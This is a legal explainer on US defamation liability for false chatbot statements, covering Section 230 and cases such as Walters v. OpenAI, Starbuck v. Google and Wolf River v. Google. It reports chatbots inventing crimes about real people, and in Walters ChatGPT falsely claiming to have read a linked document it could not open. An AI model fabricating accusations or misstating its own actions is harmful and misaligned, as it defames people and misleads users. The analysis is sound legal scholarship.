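# Defamation liability for false statements by AI chatbots

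## What a defamation claim requires and whether Section 230 blocks it

Defamation is the legal wrong of communicating a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation; libel is its written form. Since 2023 a small number of people and companies in the United States have sued AI developers for defamation, alleging that a chatbot's answers or an AI-written search summary contained damaging fabrications about them. State law sets out what the plaintiff must prove, within limits the Supreme Court has drawn from the First Amendment. Section 230, a federal statute from 1996, protects online services from liability for material that other people supply. If it also protects chatbot developers, a court can dismiss a case before anyone looks at the evidence.

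In July 2023, as Lambert recounts in *Defamation in the AI Age* (2025), the technologist Jeffery Battle sued Microsoft for $25 million. A Bing search using ChatGPT had confused him with Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist, and stated that the plaintiff had pleaded guilty to "seditious conspiracy and levying war against the United States". A language model, not a Microsoft employee, wrote that statement. Such a model builds text piece by piece, each time choosing a likely continuation of the words so far, which does not guarantee that the result is true. It can therefore attribute to a real person a crime that somebody else committed or that never happened. A false statement that a model generates and presents as true is usually called a hallucination. The court sent Battle's suit to private arbitration, so it did not decide whether Bing's answer was libel.

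### The elements of the claim

States word the elements of defamation differently. The Delaware version, as Judge Adams set out in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), has five parts: a defamatory statement, publication to a third party, reference to the plaintiff, the third party's understanding that the statement is defamatory, and injury. Tennessee's version puts more weight on the speaker's fault. In substance, a US plaintiff must show that a false and defamatory statement of fact about them reached someone else through the defendant's fault and caused harm. Chatbots raise a difficulty with each of these requirements.

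Falsity is often easy to prove, since an invented accusation has no source behind it. It is harder to show that the output counts as a statement of fact. Defamation law does not cover words that no reasonable reader would take as factual, and developers warn users that answers may be wrong. They argue that a user who has seen the warning cannot reasonably rely on the answer, an argument that helped OpenAI win *Walters v. OpenAI* in May 2025. The counterargument is that readers cannot tell from a general warning which answers are false, and that companies offer these products as a way to find information.

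The statement must also be about the plaintiff, which can be disputed when a chatbot confuses namesakes. Every part of the Bing answer may have been true of Jeffrey Battle and false of Jeffery Battle, the technologist. The test is how a reader would understand the words. A reader who had asked about the technologist would take them to refer to him, even though the developer could say that the model was describing the other man.

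Publication requires only one recipient other than the plaintiff. When a newspaper prints a libel, courts presume that somebody read it. A chatbot's answer goes to one user in a private session and may never recur in the same words. A plaintiff who discovers the falsehood by typing in their own name has proved only that they received it themselves, and the developer normally holds the records that could identify other recipients. Delaware law lets a plaintiff describe the recipients in general terms at the start of a case, but the plaintiff will eventually have to identify actual recipients. AI summaries at the top of a search page seem closer to newspaper articles, because people who run the same search may see much the same text.

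A plaintiff must usually also show harm, which can be difficult. A customer who reads a false accusation and goes elsewhere seldom explains why, and if the only user who sees the answer disbelieves it, the plaintiff may suffer no harm. The doctrine of defamation per se partly eases this burden. For certain grave accusations, typically including serious crime, a plaintiff need not prove "special damages", meaning specific financial loss. Delaware recognizes the doctrine. Tennessee does not presume damages, though its courts accept evidence of humiliation or emotional distress in place of lost money, as Adams noted.

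### Two levels of fault

Fault is where the absence of a human author matters most. The level that a plaintiff must prove depends on who the plaintiff is.

In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court held that a public official suing for libel must prove "actual malice", and it later extended the rule to public figures. Actual malice means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was; it does not require ill will. Under later cases, publishing a statement despite serious doubts about its truth counts as reckless. The plaintiff must prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, a heavier burden than the "more likely than not" standard of ordinary civil suits but lighter than proof beyond reasonable doubt.

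In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Court let each state choose its own standard for defamation claims by private individuals, as long as it required some fault. Most states chose negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. Under *Gertz*, a private plaintiff who proves only negligence on a matter of public concern can recover damages only for actual injury. Presumed and punitive damages require proof of actual malice. State rules on defamation per se are subject to this limit.

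Actual malice is a state of mind, so a plaintiff suing an institution must trace it to the "person or persons in the organization having responsibility for the publication", a Delaware Supreme Court formula that Adams applied. At a newspaper that is a reporter or an editor, but at an AI company nobody reads the answer before the user does. A plaintiff can point out that the developer knew its model sometimes hallucinates, but that is different from knowing that a particular answer is false. Once people at the company receive a complaint that its system is making a specific false statement, they can know the statement is false, and what they then do or fail to do becomes evidence.

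Libel plaintiffs rarely have direct proof of what the defendant knew, so courts accept circumstantial evidence: that the story was fabricated or wildly improbable, that the defendant had a motive, or that the defendant refused to correct a known error. These kinds of evidence are hard to apply to chatbots. Fabrication counts against a reporter because a reporter who makes up a source knows it, but a model can make up a source without any employee knowing. Adams treated the allegation that Google's output included invented sources as support for the plaintiff, but did not decide how much weight it can bear once both sides have evidence. The judge also noted that there is little case law on whose state of mind counts when the alleged defamer is an AI system.

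Negligence suits software better because it depends on what the company did, such as how it tested the model, which filters it installed and how it handled complaints, rather than on what employees believed. But a plaintiff still has to show what a reasonably careful developer would have done differently, which will usually require expert evidence, and courts have had few chances to define the standard.

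### Dismissal, discovery and summary judgment

A defendant can try to end a case before trial at two points, where the rulings look similar but the judge decides different questions. On a motion to dismiss, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a valid claim. Delaware courts require only that success be reasonably conceivable, while federal courts require that the claim be plausible, which is more than possible but less than probable. If the claim survives, discovery follows, and each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. In a chatbot case, the plaintiff may obtain usage logs, internal complaints and records of attempted fixes, most of which would be unavailable without discovery.

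Summary judgment usually comes after that exchange. The judge considers whether the evidence leaves any factual dispute for a trial, and a plaintiff who has allegations but no proof loses. The burden of clear and convincing evidence applies at this later stage. Google argued in the Starbuck case that the plaintiff had to plead actual malice to that standard, but Adams rejected the argument because the burden concerns proof, which comes after the complaint.

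A judge who refuses to dismiss a suit has not found that a chatbot defamed anybody, and a developer that wins summary judgment has won only on the record in that case. But a suit that survives dismissal can then go to discovery, which is expensive and can be embarrassing, and both pressures push defendants to settle. A defense that ends the case at the first stage is therefore very valuable, and Section 230 has long given websites that defense.

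### What Section 230 protects

Congress passed Section 230, titled *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material* in the U.S. Code, to reverse *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*. In that case, a trial court had held that an online service could be liable as a publisher because it curated what its users posted. The key provision, subsection (c)(1), forbids courts to treat a company offering an "interactive computer service" as "the publisher or speaker" of material from "another information content provider". Subsection (f)(3) defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information" online.

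The Section 230 defense has three conditions. First, the defendant must provide an interactive computer service, a broad category that probably includes a chatbot running on a company's servers. Second, the claim must treat the defendant as the publisher or speaker of the information, which defamation claims inherently do. Third, the information must come from someone other than the defendant. Almost all of the dispute about chatbots concerns this third condition.

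A website can lose Section 230 protection even when a user typed the words, because (f)(3) covers anyone responsible "in part" for creating or developing the content. Courts ask whether the defendant made a *material* contribution to what is unlawful about the content, so correcting a user's spelling doesn't make a host an author. The leading case is the Ninth Circuit's *Roommates.com*. According to an article in the Daily Journal, the housing site took an active part in creating discriminatory content by making users disclose protected characteristics through a drop-down menu before they could use the service. Courts have generally not treated recommending or ranking users' posts as a material contribution. The Second Circuit, for instance, held in 2019 that Section 230 covered Facebook's algorithms when they suggested Hamas material to users, though the Third Circuit held in 2024 that it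 did not cover TikTok's recommendations.

In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), the Fourth Circuit held that Section 230 immunity applies even to a service that knows of a specific harmful post and leaves it up. If the same immunity covered chatbot output, a victim would gain no claim against the developer by notifying it of a false statement, even repeatedly.

### Who creates a chatbot's output

Carson (2026) argued against immunity in *Testimony of Brad R. Carson*, given to a Senate committee on behalf of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group. He said the company selects the training data, fine-tunes the model and sets the terms on which it runs, so it is largely responsible for creating the output, which is therefore not the information of "another". Chris Cox, the former congressman who co-wrote Section 230, takes the same view, according to Reason.

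The first of three replies from defenders of immunity is that a model only recombines text that third parties wrote. Subsection (f)(4) gives this some support, because the providers it covers include makers of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content". But that subsection defines who may claim the defense and does not remove the third condition. At the February 2023 argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*, a case about YouTube's recommendations, Justice Neil Gorsuch said that AI now generates poetry and polemics, that such content goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing or digesting, and, as a working assumption, that the statute does not protect it. His remark has no legal force. The Court disposed of the case that May without deciding how far Section 230 reaches, as Coyer noted in *Will Section 230 Protect AI Chatbots?* (2023). In any event, the recombination argument seems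 weak for hallucinations, because no third party wrote the false accusation.

Another reply is that output depends entirely on the user's instructions, as Jess Miers, a lawyer at the trade group Chamber of Progress, argued in an article reported by GZERO Media. This argument has some force when a user asks for a false story about a named person and gets it. It has much less when a user asks who somebody is and the model supplies a criminal record, since the user contributed only a name. And because (f)(3) allows for more than one creator, the developer may be responsible even if the user is partly responsible too.

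The argument for Section 230 protection is strongest when a chatbot quotes accurately. If a newspaper article defames someone and a chatbot reproduces the passage word for word, the defamatory content comes from another provider, and the chatbot has done roughly what a search engine does when it displays an extract. A summary falls between quotation and invention, since it may drop a qualification or merge two people. Whether Section 230 protects search summaries will likely depend on how much the wording can change before the sentence becomes the developer's own.

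### What courts have decided

The closest ruling so far concerns advertisements. In *Bouck v. Meta Platforms*, investors alleged that scammers had promoted a penny stock on Facebook and Instagram using Meta's Advantage+ Creative tool, which generates additional text and images from an advertiser's message. On March 24, 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg of the Northern District of California refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. The tool would not have produced the wording without the scammers' prompting, Seeborg wrote, "but that language is still the creation of Meta". The same day, he applied Section 230 to dismiss *Suddeth v. Meta*, a suit over the same type of fraud whose plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had amplified the ads. The results differed because *Bouck* involved text that Meta's tool had generated. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad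 Copy* (Goldman, 2026) suggests reading *Bouck* to mean that the statute covers verbatim copies of indexed or user-supplied material but not new text from a model.

*Bouck* is still weak support for a general rule. Seeborg was assuming the allegations were true, and Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) points out that the decision binds no other court. Seeborg then dismissed the suit on June 11, 2026, under a federal securities statute. He reasoned that if Meta had helped write the false ads, the claim amounted to securities fraud, which the plaintiffs could not bring under state law. A defamation plaintiff does not face that problem, because the claim itself requires arguing that the developer wrote the statement, and the same argument answers a Section 230 defense.

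As of early December 2026, no US court appears to have decided whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's defamatory output. In August, Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) still described the statute's application to generative features as an issue of first impression. One reason is that defendants have not pressed the point. The court decided *Walters* on ordinary defamation principles. The Delaware opinion in *Starbuck v. Google* lists damages, publication and actual malice as Google's grounds for seeking dismissal, but not Section 230. Character.AI also left the defense out when it fought a suit over its chatbot, and a commentator told Fortune (2025) that the omission was "kind of a recognition" that the defense would probably fail. That may be right, but leaving a defense out of one motion does not concede the issue, and a defendant can generally still raise it in its answer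 to the complaint.

Section 230 has become less useful as a defense in the western states. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit held in *California v. Meta* that a company cannot immediately appeal an early ruling that rejects its Section 230 defense. Cope (2026) objects in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that services will have to fight long and costly cases before they can win. An AI developer sued in federal court in those states would have the same problem.

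### Bills to exclude AI

Several members of Congress have tried to settle by statute whether Section 230 covers AI. In June 2023, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal announced a bill to exclude AI from Section 230, as Insurance Journal (2023) reported, but Congress did not enact it. In March 2026, Carson was urging senators to pass a bill by Hawley and Senator Durbin with the same aim. Broader proposals would remove the immunity for everyone. The Sunset Section 230 Act, introduced on December 17, 2025, went to the Senate Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *Sunset Section 230 Act*. Senator Marsha Blackburn released a discussion draft in March 2026 that would repeal Section 230 two years after enactment. Mondaq reported at the time that the draft had not yet been formally introduced.

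The most specific text is in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deepfake Liability Act* (2025), which Representatives Jake Auchincloss and Celeste Maloy introduced on December 1, 2025. It would expand "creation or development" in Section 230(f)(3) to cover creation through "the use of a generative model". Rep. Auchincloss's office (2025) said the change would make clear that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content. But the wording is ambiguous, because the person who uses a generative model could as easily be the customer who types the prompt as the company that runs the model. A developer would surely argue that it means the customer. The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and the Free Speech Coalition's *Deepfake Liability Act* tracking page records no action on it since its introduction.

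## Walters v. OpenAI, 2023 to May 2025

Mark Walters hosts two nationally syndicated radio shows about gun rights. In 2023 he sued OpenAI over a false accusation of embezzlement that its chatbot, ChatGPT, had generated for a single journalist. The suit appears to have been the first to allege that a chatbot produced defamatory content, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025).

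### The conversation of May 3, 2023

The journalist was Frederick Riehl, editor of the gun-rights news site AmmoLand.com. He also sat on the board of the Second Amendment Foundation (SAF), an advocacy group, and had been friends with Walters for more than a decade. On May 3, 2023, SAF sued Robert Ferguson, the attorney general of Washington state, over his office's investigation of the group. Riehl had received a press release with a link to the complaint, so he knew roughly what the case was about before he opened ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) reconstructs what happened next, using chat logs and depositions (sworn testimony taken before trial).

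Riehl first pasted in passages from the complaint, and ChatGPT summarized them accurately. He then started a new chat and pasted only the complaint's web address. His version of ChatGPT, GPT-3.5 Turbo, had no internet connection, and the first reply included a warning that it could not open documents. When Riehl entered the address again, the reply contained an apology, a statement that ChatGPT had reviewed the document, and a summary of a nonexistent lawsuit accusing SAF's unnamed treasurer and chief financial officer of embezzlement. Riehl asked once more whether ChatGPT could read the link. The answer was yes, and the new summary named Mark Walters as the treasurer.

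When Riehl asked for the paragraph about Walters, ChatGPT generated one in the style of a court filing, with allegations that Walters had been treasurer "since at least 2012" and had manipulated bank statements to hide his thefts. In response to another request, it generated an entire complaint with a case number. Walters had never held either post, and the real complaint made no claim against him.

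Riehl searched online for the accusation and found nothing. The case number belonged to an unrelated lawsuit. He asked ChatGPT for news reports, and the reply gave a knowledge cutoff of September 2021, well before SAF filed its complaint. Finally he called Alan Gottlieb, the head of SAF and the supposed plaintiff, who told him the story was "completely made up". Riehl had established within about an hour and a half that the accusation was false, and he did not publish it. The next day he and Walters both re-entered his prompts word for word, but ChatGPT did not repeat the error.

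### The suit and the refusal to dismiss

Walters sued OpenAI on June 5, 2023, without first asking it for a correction. OpenAI moved the case to federal court, which sent it back to the Superior Court of Gwinnett County, Georgia (No. 23-A-04860-2). OpenAI then asked the state court to dismiss the case. According to Lambert, the company argued that Riehl could not have understood the output as defamatory, that a chatbot's output is not a publication, and that Walters was a public figure who could not show actual malice.

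Judge Tracie Cason of the Superior Court of Gwinnett County denied the motion in January 2024. Her one-page *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint* gives no reasons. Eugene Volokh, a law professor who has written at length on AI and libel, supposed in *Court Lets First AI Libel Case Go Forward*, on his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, that she agreed with much of Walters's response. Walters had mainly argued that these questions needed discovery. Volokh is probably right, because two of OpenAI's three arguments succeeded sixteen months later, once it had testimony to support them. By then OpenAI had reduced the third argument, about publication, to a footnote in its brief, and Cason's eventual ruling did not rest on it.

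### First ground: no statement of fact

On May 19, 2025, Cason granted summary judgment to OpenAI for three reasons. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) describes them as independent, so any one would have been enough. The first was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have understood ChatGPT's output as describing "actual facts" about Walters. In Georgia, a statement is defamatory only if a reader could reasonably understand it as describing such facts about the plaintiff.

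Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), a law firm's summary of the order, sets out the evidence. OpenAI's terms of use warned of inaccurate output, and a line below the text box repeated the warning throughout the chat. ChatGPT's replies had also disclosed that it had no internet access and that its knowledge stopped at a certain date. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT could give "flat-out fictional" answers, and he admitted that he knew this one was false. Cason concluded that Riehl did not believe the output and that it therefore carried no defamatory meaning.

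The testimony about Riehl's belief was less clear. *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) quoted him as calling the output "very convincing" and saying, "I'm clearly suspecting Mark Walters at this point". Riehl also testified that he did not know the statements were false until he spoke to Gottlieb. In a footnote to its brief, filed two months earlier, OpenAI had argued that any suspicion Riehl had concerned some other, non-public lawsuit, which no reasonable user would have inferred. A judge deciding summary judgment has to view the evidence in favor of the party opposing it, in this case Walters, who had a witness describing real suspicion.

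The order partly addresses this by holding that a reasonable user would not have believed the output "without attempting to verify it". But people check accusations because they think the accusations might be true, and under Georgia law a libel is complete once it reaches someone other than its target. The specific warnings were also weaker than they look in summary. The warning about the knowledge cutoff came after ChatGPT had named Walters. Riehl testified that he disbelieved ChatGPT's first reply, which said it had no internet access, because later replies convincingly claimed that it did. OpenAI's best evidence was that Riehl had the real complaint and knew, as a board member, that Walters had never managed SAF's money.

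### Second ground: no fault

Georgia law measures a publisher's negligence by the skill and care normal in its profession. Walters had no expert to establish that standard. OpenAI's expert, Christopher Jules White, reported that all major publicly available language models could hallucinate. He credited OpenAI with great efforts to reduce the problem by training on enormous amounts of data and then adjusting the models in response to human feedback. He also considered it technically infeasible for a developer to monitor the accuracy of answers that a model generates almost instantly. Walters did not rebut any of this. He asserted in his brief that OpenAI had not contested negligence, although OpenAI's brief had a section contesting it.

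Walters argued instead that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, knowing that it would invent things. Cason rejected this as strict liability, meaning liability regardless of how much care the defendant took. She reasoned that it would make anyone who operated a language model liable for its every mistake. This seems correct, but it answers only the broadest possible claim. A plaintiff with an expert could have asked why the model summarized a document it could not open and what it would have cost OpenAI to prevent that, but Walters offered no evidence on this.

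Cason also found Walters to be at least a limited-purpose public figure, meaning a public figure on the subjects he had chosen to involve himself in. Walters said his radio program drew 1.2 million listeners in each 15-minute segment. He objected that nobody had been debating embezzlement at SAF until ChatGPT made it up, and that a defendant cannot make someone a public figure by inventing a controversy about them. That objection would work if the controversy were embezzlement at SAF, but OpenAI defined it as the advocacy of gun-rights groups, a subject on which Walters calls himself the loudest voice in America, and Cason took a similarly broad view.

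Walters therefore needed clear and convincing evidence of actual malice. He relied on OpenAI's own warnings and on chief executive Sam Altman's remark that he probably trusted ChatGPT's answers "the least of anybody on Earth". Walters argued that these proved OpenAI knew it was circulating falsehoods, and compared the company to a neighborhood gossip who begins every story by admitting it may not be true. OpenAI cited the same warnings as proof of care, and Cason sided with OpenAI. In passages quoted in AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025), she required Walters to show that someone at OpenAI was aware "the specific challenged output itself" was probably false, and found no evidence that anyone there could have been.

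A public figure can hardly ever prove actual malice the first time a chatbot makes a false statement. OpenAI called it "highly unlikely" that Walters could ever prove it over computer output. Walters objected that a company could then escape liability simply by having a machine do the publishing. A complaint to OpenAI might have changed the analysis if ChatGPT had later repeated the statement, but Walters did not complain before suing, and ChatGPT did not repeat it.

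### Third ground: no damages

Walters's deposition decided the issue of harm. When OpenAI's lawyer asked him to confirm that he was not claiming to have been harmed, he answered, "That is correct." Nobody had ever suggested to him that they believed the accusation, and he had texted friends about the "massive publicity" the lawsuit was bringing him.

Walters still asked for presumed damages, arguing that a false accusation of crime is defamation per se. Cason held that his admission rebutted any presumption of harm. She also found that the statement touched on a matter of public concern, so presumed damages would have required actual malice under *Gertz*. Walters had cited *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), in which the Supreme Court held that a false credit report sent to five subscribers was not a matter of public concern. ChatGPT's output went to only one person. The comparison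 did not help Walters, a broadcaster falsely linked to corruption at a national advocacy group, but it could help a private person whom a chatbot falsely accuses of a private wrong.

Walters also could not recover punitive damages because Georgia requires libel plaintiffs to request a correction or retraction before seeking them, and he had not done so. He argued that a request would have been pointless because Riehl already knew the truth, and that it was unclear how OpenAI could retract a sentence from a finished private chat. Cason still applied the requirement.

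### Whether a disclaimer can defeat defamatory meaning

The order's reliance on disclaimers could matter more to other plaintiffs than anything else in it, because nearly every chatbot carries one. Volokh (2023) had already argued in *Large Libel Models* that disclaimers should not protect AI companies from liability. *Defamation, Responsibility, and Third Parties*, on The Volokh Conspiracy, reproduces that part of the article and adds an example. A gossip paper reports a "rumor" that a doctor was convicted of child molestation, and patients leave. The paper is liable even though it called the story a rumor and the patients were gullible. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, a person who repeats a libel is liable even if they say they do not believe it. Volokh reasons that if open disbelief is no defense, a notice that answers may be inaccurate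 cannot be one either. The user's acceptance of the terms of use also cannot waive the rights of the person defamed, who never agreed to them.

Volokh makes an exception for fiction and parody, which assert nothing as fact. He doubts that AI companies could use it, because they advertise their products as generally reliable. *Communications Can Be Defamatory Even If Readers Realize There's a Considerable Risk of Error*, his post on The Volokh Conspiracy, also quotes OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which warned that hallucinations can become more dangerous as models become more truthful, because users come to trust them. Readers who took a disclaimer seriously in 2023 may therefore take it less seriously when the model is better.

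Volokh seems to have the better argument on general disclaimers, and Georgia precedent gives him some support. Walters cited *Smith v. Stewart*, a 2008 appeals decision under which even labeling a work "fiction" or a "novel" does not settle whether readers could take a passage as fact. OpenAI relied on decisions from other courts in which cautious wording had protected the speaker, but Walters pointed out that those cases involved opinions and predictions, such as a claim that an audit "should prove" fraud. ChatGPT's paragraph about Walters contained no such hedge.

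A judge could accept everything Volokh wrote about disclaimers and still rule for OpenAI. The company had also invoked a separate Georgia rule that a statement is not defamatory if the people who received it did not take it as fact. The patients in Volokh's example believe the rumor and act on it, but a judge could find that Riehl never believed the output.

AEI, a think tank, defends the result as good policy because it rewards companies for warning users and reducing errors, and pushes journalists to check chatbot output. The case for rewarding error reduction is strong. But warnings cost a developer almost nothing, and the person defamed cannot act on them. Journalists who republish a falsehood can be sued, but an employer who quietly rejects an applicant after reading one publishes nothing. If a standard disclaimer were enough, developers would have something close to the immunity that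 a New York University law clinic had urged Cason to avoid, as Law360 reported in *Amicus Warns Against Immunity, Lays Out Path Forward In ChatGPT Defamation Case*.

### How far the ruling reaches

Law professor Eric Goldman thought the case was too weak to teach much. In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on his blog, he wrote that Walters should never have sued and should have dropped the case as soon as he admitted he had suffered no damage. He added that if disclaimers alone defeat liability, "this litigation genre is moot".

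He worried about using industry standards to judge negligence. A company as large as OpenAI mostly sets the standard and so will probably always meet it, while smaller developers without its resources may not. The test also raises factual questions that are expensive to litigate, including what the industry is, what its standards are, and whether the defendant should have adopted a newer technique that works better. A developer could spend heavily even if it won on all of them. OpenAI avoided those costs in *Walters* only because the plaintiff did not rebut its expert.

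Much of the outcome depended on what Riehl knew and did. He knew the accused man and the organization, had the real document, checked before acting and never repeated the story as true. A customer looking up an unfamiliar contractor would have none of those advantages and might hire somebody else. The law firm Quinn Emanuel (2026) therefore describes the decision as reassuring developers "on narrow grounds". Cason's reasoning on fault could apply more widely, because other judges may well agree that knowing a model makes mistakes is not in itself negligence, and that actual malice requires knowledge about the particular statement.

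Other courts are free to disagree with the ruling. Wilson Sonsini (2025), one of OpenAI's law firms, called it "precedent-setting", but a superior court in Georgia is a trial court, and its judgment binds only the parties to the case. Even another judge in Gwinnett County could reject Cason's reasoning, because lower courts have to follow the appellate courts above them, not other trial courts. Federal courts and courts in other states can follow the reasoning if they find it convincing. A ruling from Georgia's Court of Appeals or Supreme Court would have bound trial judges throughout the state, but not a court in Delaware or Minnesota applying its own state's law.

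## Lawsuits and rulings after Walters, 2025 to 2026

Most plaintiffs who sued after *Walters* had stronger facts. Several could point to readers who took a false statement seriously, and two had complained to Google before it generated at least some of the statements they sued over. None appears to have won damages in a US court. The Wall Street Journal had found no such award over an AI chatbot by October 2025, according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*. The 2026 US rulings against Google decided only that two suits could continue.

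### Starbuck v. Meta

Robby Starbuck is a conservative activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programs. In August 2024, while he was targeting Harley-Davidson, a dealership unhappy with him posted a screenshot from Meta's AI chatbot, Fortune reported. The chatbot had falsely stated that he took part in the January 6, 2021 riot at the US Capitol. He sued Meta in April 2025. Unlike Walters, he could point to a reader who had passed the false statement on to hurt him.

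Meta settled with Starbuck in August 2025 and made him an adviser on political bias in its AI, so no court ruled on Meta's defenses. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* quotes Nina Brown, a professor of media law at Syracuse University, who expects companies to settle any AI defamation suit in which they are vulnerable. If she is right, the cases that reach final judgment will tend to be the weaker ones, and the case law will look more favorable to developers than the claims as a whole would justify.

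### Wolf River Electric v. Google

In September 2024, employees of Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar installer, found that Google's AI Overviews falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company for deceptive sales practices. The company's complaint, *LTL LED, LLC v. Google LLC* (2025), reproduces several versions of the false claim. One dated the lawsuit to April 2022 and another to March 2024. Google's autocomplete also suggested "Wolf River Electric lawsuit" when people typed only the company's name. Some Overviews advised readers to contact the attorney general, and Wolf River alleges that several customers filed complaints as a result.

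The attorney general had sued other solar companies in 2022 and a group of solar lenders in 2024. The first Overview cited four sources. According to Wolf River, two of them, the attorney general's 2022 announcement and a local news report about it, never mention the company. The other two were a customer review and a Minnesota Star Tribune article about hidden fees. Wolf River says neither reports a lawsuit against it, but does not claim that the article never mentions the company. Google may therefore be able to contest some of the lesser statements about sales tactics, but the invented lawsuit will be much harder to defend.

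Wolf River has unusually direct evidence of harm. One customer canceled a $150,000 contract even after the chief executive explained that the statements were false. Another sent a sales representative a screenshot of the Overview. A nonprofit canceled about $174,000 of work, citing "several lawsuits in the last year". The canceled contracts itemized in the original complaint total about $364,000, but the company says it lost $24.7 million in 2024 and later estimated its damages at $110 million to $210 million. Most of those losses would have to come from customers who never explained why they went elsewhere, which makes them difficult to prove.

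Google said publicly that mistakes happen with new technology and that it "acted quickly to fix it", but PPC Land reported that a search on November 11, 2025 still returned the false claim. Google's disclaimer may not help it much. Wolf River alleges that users saw the disclaimer only after clicking "Show more", and that it said generative AI was "experimental" and told them to consult a professional for legal advice. Some of Wolf River's later exhibits are weaker because they come from searches in May 2025 that combined the attorney general with the names of the company and its chief financial officer, so the person searching had suggested the connection.

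In *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), Volokh calls the case "considerably stronger" than earlier ones because Wolf River appears to be a private plaintiff with real financial losses. If so, it would need to prove only negligence to recover for those losses.

No court appears to have ruled on the merits by early December 2026, because the parties spent months disputing which court should hear the case. Google moved it to federal court on June 9, 2025. Large companies usually prefer federal court, as The Volokh Conspiracy notes, partly because federal judges have a reputation for dismissing cases more readily. A defendant has thirty days to move a case after receiving a document that shows it qualifies, which here meant that more than $75,000 was at stake. The letter Wolf River served with its complaint on March 14 gave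 the $24.7 million figure. On January 9, 2026, Judge Jeffrey Bryan held that Google had missed the deadline and sent the case back to state court.

### Starbuck v. Google: publication and disclaimers

Starbuck sued Google in Delaware on October 22, 2025, over 22 statements its AI products generated between August 14 and October 17. These included false claims that several women had accused him of sexual assault, that he had a criminal record, and that he had shot a man in the leg. Google has not argued that any of the statements is true. Starbuck says he now fears an attack on himself or his family, and he seeks $15 million.

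A Google spokesperson said most of the allegations concerned Bard, an earlier chatbot whose problems Google had addressed in 2023, according to ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says*. That is hard to reconcile with the 22 statements, which all date from 2025. Google made a stronger argument in a court filing quoted in TechYes' *Google robby starbuck defamation lawsuit ai chatbot*, where it accused Starbuck of "misuse of developer tools to induce hallucinations" and pointed out that he had not disclosed his prompts. If he deliberately prompted the system to produce the statements, perhaps no one else read them.

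On July 24, 2026, Adams refused to dismiss the suit. In the opinion, the judge assumed that Starbuck's allegations were true but expressly did not endorse them. Google had accepted, for the purposes of the motion, that an AI output can be defamatory, so the judge did not have to decide that either.

On the element of publication, Google argued that Starbuck had not identified anyone who received the statements. He had alleged that his children and colleagues saw them, and that two people he did not name had asked him about similar claims in 2025. He also relied on an answer in which Google's AI "admitted" giving false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that Starbuck claimed the system constantly fabricated information but wanted the court to believe it on this point. Adams replied that the system might track its users and have counted them correctly, and that this possibility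 was enough at this stage. The judge therefore inferred that at least some of those users had received the 22 statements.

That inference will probably fail unless records obtained from Google in discovery support it. A chatbot does not normally have access to its developer's usage logs, and language models are prone to inventing exact numbers like this one. The two people who approached Starbuck may be more useful, but his lawyer acknowledged that they would have to be named and questioned under oath, which was "probably our problem at that stage". Google's logs could help him more than the number or the two people if they show that ordinary users received the same accusations.

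Google relied heavily on *Walters*, where the court had found that the only reader did not believe ChatGPT. Adams noted that Delaware law does not require the recipient to believe a defamatory statement, as long as they would understand it to be defamatory. Defendants sued under Delaware law therefore lose one of OpenAI's best arguments. Google also asked the court to take judicial notice of its disclaimers, that is, to accept their contents without evidence. Adams declined because nothing showed what the disclaimers said or which users had seen them. He left open whether a disclaimer could defeat the claim if Google proves those facts.

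### Starbuck v. Google: actual malice

The parties agreed, for this motion, that Starbuck is a public figure, so he will have to prove actual malice. His most striking allegation is another chatbot "admission", in which Google's AI allegedly said it had a "deliberate, engineered bias" meant to damage people Google executives disagree with politically. Adams acknowledged the theory was sensational but would not disregard it before discovery. For the theory to hold, the AI would have to be able to examine its own design, recognize that Google had built it to defame people like Starbuck, and report this accurately.

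In *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, an article for AEI, Clay Calvert (2026) borrows the judge's word and calls the admission a "sensational" theory for proving actual malice. When Starbuck sued, Volokh (2025) wrote on The Volokh Conspiracy that the supposed admissions were "red herrings" and doubted that statements by a company's AI about the facts or the law could count as admissions.

Volokh is right about the value of the model's admissions as evidence. The model produced its account of Google's motives the same way it produced its stories about Starbuck, and nothing suggests it had access to any executive's thinking. The complaint also quotes a statement from Gemini, Bard's successor, that it had a "dangerous tendency to fabricate information when prompted about Robby Starbuck". If true, this is a reason to distrust the other admissions. Emails or design documents could show that Google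 built in a bias, but Starbuck would need to find them.

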